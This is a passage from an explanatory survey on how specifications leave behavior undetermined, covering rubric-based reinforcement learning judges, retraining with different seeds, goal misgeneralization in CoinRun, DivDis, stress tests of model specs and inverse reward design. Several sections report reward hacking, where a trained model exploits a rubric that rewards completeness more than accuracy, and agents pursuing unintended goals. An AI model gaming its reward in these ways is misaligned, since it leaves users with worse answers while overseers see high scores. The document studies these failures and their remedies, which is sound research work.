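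More direct evidence comes from 931 criteria that the model never met at the start. After plain GRPO, the model met 35.02% of them in at least one of eight unguided responses, compared with 42.86% after the full method. For the narrower criteria, the researchers checked how often the rewards ranked responses in the same order as an independent judge. Agreement rose from 57.74% to 60.77%. Shuffling the narrower criteria made the rewards separate even more pairs of responses, but agreement fell to 53.62%. Differences in reward are therefore useful only if they reflect the quality of the responses.

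### Credit without the required evidence

So far the judge's marks have been correct. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) study the reverse fault, which they call *vacuous credit*, where the judge gives a response credit for something it doesn't contain. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the answer depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

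A single wrong mark can reverse whether training encourages or discourages a response. If the judge wrongly credits response 4 in the rash example with listing warning signs, that response's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the group's average rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The worst response then ties for best, and its advantage changes from −1.26 to +0.82. If the judge makes the same mistake for all four responses, the advantages don't change, but the criterion is recorded as always met when none of the responses lists warning signs.

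To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything that the criterion required but kept the generic statements. The other deleted generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges then marked the edited versions:

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the generic statements |
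|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

This is a form of mutation testing that changes the response, not the specification. A reliable judge would have withdrawn nearly all the credit in the first column. The figures may be somewhat too high if GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content. They also don't measure how often responses get undeserved credit in ordinary training, because the researchers created these omissions on purpose.

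Judges also appear to give undeserved credit often during training. Yang and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model mark its responses to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini marked about 40% of the criteria as met when the stronger judge rejected them. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias in either judge wouldn't make one score rise while the other falls.

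Fan and Yoon's remedy has the judge score each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content, then uses the lowest of the three scores. Their method also rewrites ambiguous criteria during training and adjusts the weights. It beat plain GRPO in every comparison, by 6 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and by 1.3 to 3.8 points on three other benchmarks. Much of the PubMedQA gain may have little to do with preventing vacuous credit, since other variants of GRPO without these checks came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of the method. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points on one benchmark and 2.59 on another, which is a better estimate of their effect. Each result comes from a single training run.

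A better judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. In an experiment with a strong judge, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained model with the same model before training. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The rubric rewarded complete answers more directly than it penalized long-winded, inaccurate or irrelevant ones. A developer who looked only for criteria that had no effect would have missed this imbalance.

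### What an inactive criterion reveals

A criterion is inactive only relative to one prompt, one group of responses and one stage of training. Small groups exaggerate the problem. If the model meets a criterion with probability p, all G responses get the same mark with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the model meets a criterion 90% of the time, all the responses will meet it in 43% of groups of eight, but in only 19% of groups of sixteen. If the model meets a criterion 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight will contain no response that meets it. A developer who wants to know whether a criterion matters should therefore combine marks from several groups, and from several prompts if the criterion recurs.

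Training also changes which criteria are inactive. On the question about the man with high ammonia, the untrained model never met five of the ten criteria. After plain GRPO, at least four of eight responses met each of those five. These criteria had no effect at first, so the initial improvement presumably came from other criteria or other questions. They could contribute once a few responses met them.

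For the same reason, a developer shouldn't delete a criterion just because it has no effect while every response meets it. If response 1 in the rash example stopped using clear language, its reward would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, so the criterion discourages the model from abandoning the behavior later.

A criterion that is always met may describe something the model already does reliably, as Tyagi and colleagues found for most of their criteria on writing style. It may also be too coarse, or the judge may be unable to assess it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, face a similar ambiguity when all responses in a group get the same total reward. This happened in 27% to 44% of the groups they checked during one training run. They measure how much the responses differ in wording and meaning, then skip the group if the responses are nearly identical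 and treat the rubric as at fault if they vary. This is a reasonable first guess, but two quite different responses can be equally good.

Fan and Yoon's deletion test checks a single criterion more directly. If removing the required content makes the judge withdraw credit, the judge can probably assess the criterion, and uniform marks are good evidence that the model meets it reliably. If the credit remains, the marks provide no evidence about the behavior. *RuACT* doesn't separate its always-met criteria in this way, so the responses may not have met some of the 35.69% at all.

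## Systems that pass the same tests and behave differently elsewhere

The checks described so far start from a known part of a specification, such as a weight, a clause or a rubric criterion. Developers can also find gaps without choosing a part first, by producing several systems that pass all the tests and comparing them on new inputs. If the systems behave differently on those inputs, the tests did not determine that behavior.

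Suppose two delivery robots can sense wet floors and learn their penalties from the route that the designer approved in world A. That route doesn't limit the wet-floor penalty w, so one robot may learn w = 0 and the other w = 10. On a new map, they can take either 4 steps with one wet cell or 6 dry steps. The first robot takes the shorter route for a total penalty of 4, and the second takes the dry route for a total penalty of 6. This difference gives the designer a reason to consider wet floors, which they had never thought about.

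The designer doesn't need to know the right route in advance to notice this. When a question has one correct answer and two systems answer differently, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on a share d of the inputs, their error rates satisfy

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

Two systems that disagree on 20% of inputs must have an average error rate of at least 10%. Agreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because both systems can make the same mistake.

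### Retraining with a different random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) turned this comparison into a systematic test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They look at the whole *pipeline* that produces a model, from the training data to the final check on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. A pipeline is *underspecified* if it could return many different models with similar error on the held-out examples. More generally, underspecification means that several different systems or objectives satisfy every check equally well.

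One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days that a person stays infectious on average. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is

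1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD

which is 30% in the first case and 4.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the initial guess for D that they gave the fitting program.

A *random seed* determines a neural network's initial weights and other random choices during training, and developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They then tested the copies on ordinary pictures from the ImageNet collection, on corrupted versions of the same pictures, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

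| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied about twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

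Two copies can also make the same number of mistakes on different pictures, which average accuracy doesn't show. A pair of copies gave different answers for 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. ObjectNet shares only 113 classes of objects with ImageNet, so a fairer comparison uses ordinary pictures of those classes, for which the figure was 24.5%. Part of the increase from 24.5% to 50.9% occurs because when models make more mistakes, more of their answers can differ.

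In the medical case, ten models screened photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The models differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. D'Amour and colleagues measured each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The AUC varied more between models on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Scores also vary more in smaller samples, and there were only 287 photographs from the new camera and 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for sample size (p = 0.007).

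Two of the retinal models gave almost equally reliable risk estimates for the four familiar types of camera, but clearly different ones for the fifth. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get quite different risk estimates depending on a random number.

### Failures that every copy shares

Retraining a model and comparing the copies helps distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between the training data and the real task. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in both the training data and the held-out examples, so the most accurate model had to use it. Every well-trained copy would therefore fail in the same way on unmarked skin, and comparing the copies would not reveal the problem.

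The two problems need different remedies. To remove the reliance on ink, the developer has to change the data or the training objective, which may lower accuracy on the original held-out examples. An underspecified pipeline may already be able to return a good model, in which case the developer only needs another test or constraint to select it.

Both problems can occur together. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of the 50 image classifiers by 56 points, while the standard deviation between them was only 2.4 points, so most of the loss was common to all of them. But a shared failure doesn't prove that the data made it unavoidable, because a training method can produce the same behavior every time even when the data allow others. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat variation between seeds as a conservative indicator, since a few dozen copies cover only a small part of what the pipeline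 could return.

### Later results on seeds and scale

Choosing the model with the best held-out score can even mean choosing the worst one for other data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech-recognition models that differed only in their random seed. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the source of their training data, their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection, they were as much as 8.57 points apart, and the best model on LibriSpeech was the worst. With six models, this reversal would happen one time in six if the two scores were unrelated, so the 8.57-point gap is the more important result.

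Larger models may be less sensitive to the random seed, but only in some respects. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of language models during training. Models with different seeds first became more alike and then diverged. Only the larger ones slowly became more alike again. Predictions of common words and grammatical words such as "the" converged faster and more reliably than predictions of rare words and content words. So the seed matters least for the most frequent words, which contribute most to an average score.

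A model that experts would reject can also be as accurate as a sensible one. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), Vallon, Overman and colleagues predicted ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer, using records of 85,432 patients. Their first model sometimes predicted better survival when the cancer was more advanced and everything else was the same. They surveyed five clinicians, identified nine features that should only lower the predicted survival, such as age and tumor stage, and trained a second model with these requirements built in. Both models had an AUC of 0.77.

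The requirements from the survey were in effect an addition to the specification, but the accuracy test could not check them. The two models' predictions became more similar as the researchers added training data, but the difference leveled off instead of disappearing. More data of the same kind probably could not have replaced asking the clinicians.

### CoinRun and the coin that never moved

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. In these levels, an agent that pursued the coin would behave exactly like one that just headed for the right-hand end.

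When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but mostly by accident. A script that chose at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50% of levels, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

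The reward function in CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) emphasize in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system trained on a correct specification may still not pursue the intended goal in other environments. The problem in this case was that no training level could show whether the agent had learned to seek the coin or the end of the level.

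The training levels also failed to separate two versions of the wrong goal: reaching the wall at the end of the level and moving right. The agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how promising each position was. The second gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

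Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the levels (about 2,000) made the agents much more likely to pursue it, and more random placement helped further. But small variations are not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers spread the cheese over a region near the corner, the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, presumably because going to the corner first is only a short detour if the cheese is nearby.

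Training levels are therefore useful when the two goals require clearly different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these *distinguishing levels*. Its agents did well on the other levels, and when they scored badly on distinguishing levels, they were competently pursuing the wrong goal.

The length of a test can also determine whether it separates two goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so an agent that always collected shields did nearly as well as one that collected them only when it needed them. In 200-step episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem, because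 its training included the period after the monsters were gone.

Retraining with new seeds might not have revealed the gap in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues report that the behavior was consistent across seeds, even though the levels left the goal open. Seeds can matter in similar tasks. In another maze, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem when given a choice between the gem and a red line. A follow-up study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this task and found that changing only the seed could change which object an agent preferred. A developer can't count on new seeds to produce such differences, so a method that deliberately looks for different solutions would be better.

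### Training models to disagree

DivDis, a method that Lee, Yao and Finn introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), does this for classifiers. Suppose the training pictures show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. Two simple rules fit them perfectly:

| Picture | Classifying by animal | Classifying by background |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (in training) | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand (in training) | camel | camel |
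| Cow on sand | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow |

DivDis trains one network with two or more *heads*, which share most of the network but make separate predictions. It needs labeled training pictures and a set of unlabeled pictures from the new setting. Training minimizes

Σ L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ B(f_i)

where f_i is the prediction of head i. The first term, L, penalizes errors on the labeled pictures, so every head has to fit them. The second adds up the *mutual information* I between each pair of heads on the unlabeled pictures, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. The third, B, keeps a head from giving the same answer for every new picture. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms.

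The second term pushes the mutual information between the two heads' answers on the new pictures toward zero. If it simply rewarded disagreement, one head could reverse every answer of the other while relying on the same feature. Minimizing mutual information discourages this, because mutual information is as high for opposite answers as for identical ones. If the four kinds of pictures in the table are equally common, the animal and background rules agree on half of them, and knowing one rule's answer reveals nothing about the other's, so their mutual information is zero.

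To choose between the heads, DivDis ranks the unlabeled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ. The developer gets the correct labels for the top few and keeps the head that predicted the most of them correctly. In the example, one labeled picture of a cow on sand would be enough. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, but a single label was enough in one of their experiments.

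In Lee and colleagues' main test, models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds after training only on pictures of waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, while two independently trained models reached 34.8%, which is worse than guessing. Letting the developer choose between the two with the same kind of extra labels raised this only to 36.0%, because both models had learned to rely on the background.

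This is good evidence that ordinary retraining can miss an alternative that the data allow, but weaker evidence that DivDis will find the right one. On one version of a task with celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, lower than that of the best competing methods when they were tuned with extra information. DivDis also needs unlabeled inputs in which the features don't always appear together. If every new picture of a cow also has grass in it, there are no pictures of cows on which the heads can differ.

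Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun. Their program used unlabeled images from 50 levels with a moved coin to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then saw a typical high-scoring image for each function and chose the correct function. After further training with that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, which required no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

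These results are encouraging because one bit of human input resolved an ambiguity that remained after 100,000 levels. But the algorithm is proprietary, which makes the work hard to check, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practiced in levels where the coin had been moved. Other researchers have used CoinRun to study agents that can ask for help.

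### Disagreement about a written specification

Companies usually train several language models to follow the same written rules, so outsiders can compare these models without training their own. Tests of individual clauses rarely show what happens when two clauses conflict, so for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will cut costs by half.

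Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote descriptions of seven possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and matched each model's answer to one of them. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' scores on one value or the other, whichever is larger. If five models score 6, 6, 1, 1 and 1, for example, the standard deviation is 2.4. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

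The researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec to see whether disagreement pointed to problems in a specification. Three judge models read the whole document and voted on each answer. An answer failed if the majority labeled it a violation or unclear.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of the five failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
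| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The result in the middle column is to be expected, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is more informative, because if the rules were clear, a wide range of answers should usually include at least one that complies. When all five fail, the rules may be unclear. All five failed about 5 times as often in the high-disagreement sample as in the random one. The rate was 9.7% for the requests with the highest disagreement and 0.7% for those with the lowest, a ratio of more than 13. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, that violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent, refers to cases where all five models failed.

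Reading such cases revealed conflicting clauses. For some risky requests with a possible research use, helping violated the safety rules, while refusing violated the rule to assume good intentions. In other cases, the models' answers differed widely but all complied with the specification. For example, every model refused to explain how to build a weapon for self-defense, but only some suggested safe alternatives. The judges accepted both kinds of answer, so the specification apparently doesn't settle how helpful a refusal should be.

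Disagreement doesn't prove that the specification is at fault. Difficult requests may cause both more disagreement and more mistakes even when the rules are clear, and the study doesn't separate this explanation from unclear rules. The five models also differed in size and training, which could have contributed to their disagreement. The results also depend heavily on the judges. When a response counted as a failure if any one judge failed it, all five models failed on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests instead of 9.7%.

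A developer can find unclear wording by looking at where the judges disagree. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. One judge, o3, accepted it because nothing in it was false. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The developer could resolve this by stating whether the rule on factual accuracy covers omissions.

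### Requirements missing from prompts

Developers who build products on language models often leave requirements out of their prompts because the model seems to meet them anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable this is, using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each test prompt stated half of its task's requirements and omitted the rest, and the researchers measured how often the answers met each one.

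In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. But omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. Models reliably met omitted format requirements in 70.7% of cases, compared with 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travelers about the weather. A developer who tries a few ordinary requests is also least likely to notice when these conditional requirements are missing.

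A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement can stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on the same prompts. In 5.9% of cases where the prompt omitted a requirement, an update lowered the rate of meeting it by more than 20%. Drops this large were almost twice as common as when the prompt stated the requirement. After one minor update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support in product descriptions. A developer who had tested only the earlier version would have had no warning, because neither the prompt nor the name of the service had changed.

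Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts is therefore an easy way to find unstated requirements. Where the versions consistently differ, the developer can ask which behavior they want. But adding every answer to the prompt is not a complete solution, because Yang and colleagues found that models followed each requirement less reliably as more were stated at once, with a drop of as much as 19%. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. They got better results by stating only the requirements that a model didn't already meet, which made the prompts 43% shorter. They also recommend continuing to test the omitted requirements, because the model might stop meeting them after an update.

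### Agreement on the same unstated assumption

Comparing systems can't reveal a mistake they all make, and such mistakes can be common. On ordinary pictures, a pair of the image classifiers with different seeds disagreed on 16.0%, but their average error rate was 24.1%. Even if both were wrong every time they disagreed, those disagreements would account for only 16.0 points of the error rate, so the pair must have given the same wrong answer for at least 8.1% of the pictures. On ObjectNet, the same calculation gives at least 23.2%.

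Written rules can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All five OpenAI models refused, so a search for disagreement among them would not have found this case. The judges found that the refusals violated the Model Spec, which requires models to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. Whether that rule should apply to a question of medical fact is debatable, and the Model Spec would be better if it were clear on this.

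In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured this limit for programming. Several tools use a language model to generate multiple programs and treat differences between them as a sign that the task description is unclear. Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on versions of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, with descriptions that had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They counted two programs as indistinguishable if they gave the same outputs on all the benchmark's test inputs.

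With ten programs per task, all ten were indistinguishable for 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With 25 programs, the range was still 23.8% to 61.6%. Agreement can be harmless if the programs do what the user intended, but for 23% to 55% of the flawed descriptions, the model settled on a single wrong interpretation. No program could satisfy every requirement of a contradictory description, so "wrong" in those cases only means different from the original benchmark, though a developer would still want to know about the contradiction.

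The problem also occurs in tasks that nobody changed on purpose. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes text with whole and decimal numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest whole number. Both readings are reasonable, but the model's answers didn't reveal the ambiguity because they consistently followed the same reading.

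Drawing more samples can reveal another interpretation only if the model sometimes produces it. At 95% confidence, ten identical results rule out only interpretations that the model produces more than 26% of the time, and 25 identical results rule out those it produces more than 11% of the time. Richter and Papadakis estimate that lowering this threshold to 1% takes about 300 programs per task, at a cost of more than $391 for one run of the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

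This limits tools that ask the user a question only when the programs differ. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini on ambiguous tasks, such questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%. With the original descriptions, the model solved 75.8%. In 23% of the ambiguous tasks, it produced a wrong program without asking anything. In other conversations, it asked about a minor difference between two programs that were both wrong for a more basic reason.

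Disagreement is still worth looking for, because with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 2.79 times as common for flawed descriptions as for the originals, on average across tasks. Examples of inputs and outputs in a description also help. Flawed descriptions lowered accuracy much less on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, two benchmarks that include such examples, than on MBPP. But examples don't prevent agreement on a wrong answer. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder tasks, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same wrong solution every time for about 32% of tasks, whether the description was original or flawed.

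Richter and Papadakis compared programs from one model at a time. Comparing programs from different models might reveal more, although models with similar training may share the same assumptions. A developer could also ask a model for several interpretations, much as DivDis trains its heads to disagree, and then look for an input on which they give different answers. For the maximum-value task, that input could be a list containing 5 and 7.5, and the user would only have to say which of the two the answer should be.

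## Inferring the intended reward from the environments where a reward was tested

Comparing two robots with different wet-floor penalties can show the designer that the tests left a question open. A single robot can also keep track of that question and account for it when planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* for this purpose. The method treats the *proxy reward*, the function the designer wrote down, as evidence about the *intended reward*, the function that would express what the designer wants in every situation. The inference depends on the environments where the designer tested the proxy.

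They compare this to everyday language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, if a designer tested a robot on maps with puddles and left the wet-floor weight w at 0, the designer probably doesn't mind puddles. If the designer tested only world A, the same 0 is very weak evidence of that.

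### A model of how designers choose rewards

To draw such inferences, the robot needs a model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to write a proxy if the behavior it produces in the tests is good according to the intended reward:

P(proxy | intended, tests) ∝ exp(β × expected intended reward of the proxy's behavior in the tests)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," and β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and at a very high β the designer almost always picks one that works as well as possible in the tests. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the intended reward:

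P(intended | proxy, tests) ∝ P(intended) × exp(β × expected intended reward of the proxy's behavior in the tests) / Z(intended)

P(intended) is the *prior*, the probability of the candidate before anyone looks at the proxy, and the result is the *posterior*. Z is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without dividing by Z, a candidate that gave every route 100 extra points would seem to fit any proxy very well.

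Suppose that half of the possible proxies send the robot along the clean route in world A, that the other half send it across the lawn, and that β = 1. If the intended lawn penalty g is 3, the clean route earns −6 and the lawn route −7, so the designer writes a clean-route proxy with probability

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷) = 73%

If the intended g is 1, the lawn route earns −5 and the designer writes a clean-route proxy with a probability of only 27%. The designer did write one, so if 1 and 3 were equally likely beforehand, the intended g is now 3 with probability 73%. An intended g of 30 would fit even better, because a designer who minded the lawn that much would almost always write a clean-route proxy. The 3 in the written formula affects this inference only through the route it produces.

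The weight w is inert in world A, so it affects neither the exponential nor Z, and its posterior equals its prior (as long as the prior doesn't link w to other weights). If the robot starts by giving w = 0 and w = 10 a 50% probability each, it will still give them those probabilities after a thousand dry maps.

Z is hard to compute because it covers every possible proxy, and finding the behavior of each one means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. If θ is the list of weights in a candidate reward, the formula in the Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conference paper is

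Z(θ) ≈ exp(θ·φ_θ) + Σ exp(β θ·φ_i)

where φ_i counts the features (such as steps, grass cells and wet cells) that the robot encounters under sampled proxy i, and φ_θ counts those it encounters under θ itself. The first term has no β, and another version of the paper also leaves out its "exp." Both omissions look like misprints, since the candidate is just one more possible proxy and should enter the sum in the same way as the others.

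The second approximation sums over routes instead of proxies:

Z(θ) ≈ (Σ exp(θ·φ(route)))^β

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how the proxy reward would make it behave in the test environments, treats that behavior as β demonstrations by an expert, and infers a reward from them. The limits on what behavior can reveal about a reward therefore apply here too.

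### Averaging and worst-case planning

Now suppose the robot arrives in world C, where it can take 4 steps with one wet cell or 10 dry steps. Its costs are:

| Route | Cost if w = 0 | Cost if w = 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 4 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| Dry | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that minimizes the average cost takes the wet route. A cautious robot, which minimizes the worst-case cost, takes the dry one.

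Averaging gives the same result as planning with the average weight, w = 5, so it ignores how uncertain that weight is. It still differs from taking the proxy literally. On the earlier map where the dry route took only 6 steps, a robot with w = 0 went through the water, but an averaging robot would take the dry route because the wet route's average cost is 9.

In world C, the cautious robot wastes 6 steps on every delivery if the designer doesn't mind wet floors, and saves only 4 points if the designer does. At even odds it does slightly worse than the averaging robot, which would switch to the dry route if the probability of w = 10 rose above 60%. But the 50% used here comes entirely from the prior, not from evidence. The case for worst-case planning is strongest when the probabilities are this unreliable and a mistake could do great harm.

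### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer has thought of dirt, grass and targets but not lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot senses | Problem with the proxy |
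|---|---|---|
| Side effects | a correct label for each type of terrain, including lava | the training map has no lava, so the weight on lava is inert |
| Reward hacking | labels from two sensors that always agree in training | lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, which vary with the terrain | a formula fitted to the three familiar terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
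| Classifier features | the output of a classifier for the three familiar terrains | the classifier has no category for lava |

In the first two conditions, the researchers drew the proxy at random. In the other two, they gave targets a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. For raw observations, they fitted a linear formula to these rewards using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. They compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning. For each robot, they measured the share of runs in which it entered lava.

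Inverse reward design reliably reduced the problem in the first two conditions. With two sensors, for example, the robot inferred that a reward based on either sensor would have worked in training, so it went to a target that both sensors recognized.

The results with raw observations were similar, which is more impressive because the robot had no label for lava. Many linear formulas score dirt, grass and targets correctly but differ in how they score lava, because its sensor readings are different. The robot avoided cells where the formulas' scores differed, so it could avoid lava even if nobody had thought of it, as long as its sensors responded to lava differently.

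All the robots, including those that used inverse reward design, did worse with classifier features. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target, and after that the robot could no longer detect that the cell was unusual. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that classifying the terrain first also made it harder to infer suitable weights. A developer who wants a system to detect unfamiliar situations should therefore check for them before any step that sorts inputs into familiar categories.

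The experiments measured only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have received a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how much the caution reduced the robot's performance on its task.

### Why worst-case planning needs a reference point

Worst-case planning has a technical problem that averaging doesn't. Adding the same number to every route's reward never changes which route is best under a given candidate. But if the number differs between candidates, it can change which candidate gives a route its worst score. The cautious robot's choice then depends on where the designer happened to put zero. In world C, for example, the rewards can be measured from zero, from the dry route or from the wet route:

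| Measured from | Wet route (w = 0, w = 10) | Dry route (w = 0, w = 10) | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4, −14 | −10, −10 | dry |
| The dry route | +6, −4 | 0, 0 | dry |
| The wet route | 0, 0 | −6, +4 | wet |

In every row, the wet route is 6 points better if w = 0 and 4 points worse if w = 10. Yet the cautious robot goes through the water in the last row, because the wet route is the reference there and can never score below zero. In general, the robot chooses the reference option unless an alternative is better under every candidate. The reference should therefore be safe to fall back on.

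Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first is the starting state, which tends to make the robot stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. The second is the average features from training, which makes the robot try to behave much as it would have in the training environment. The third option compares each route with the other routes available under the same candidate. The training features worked best in a preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with a set of baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

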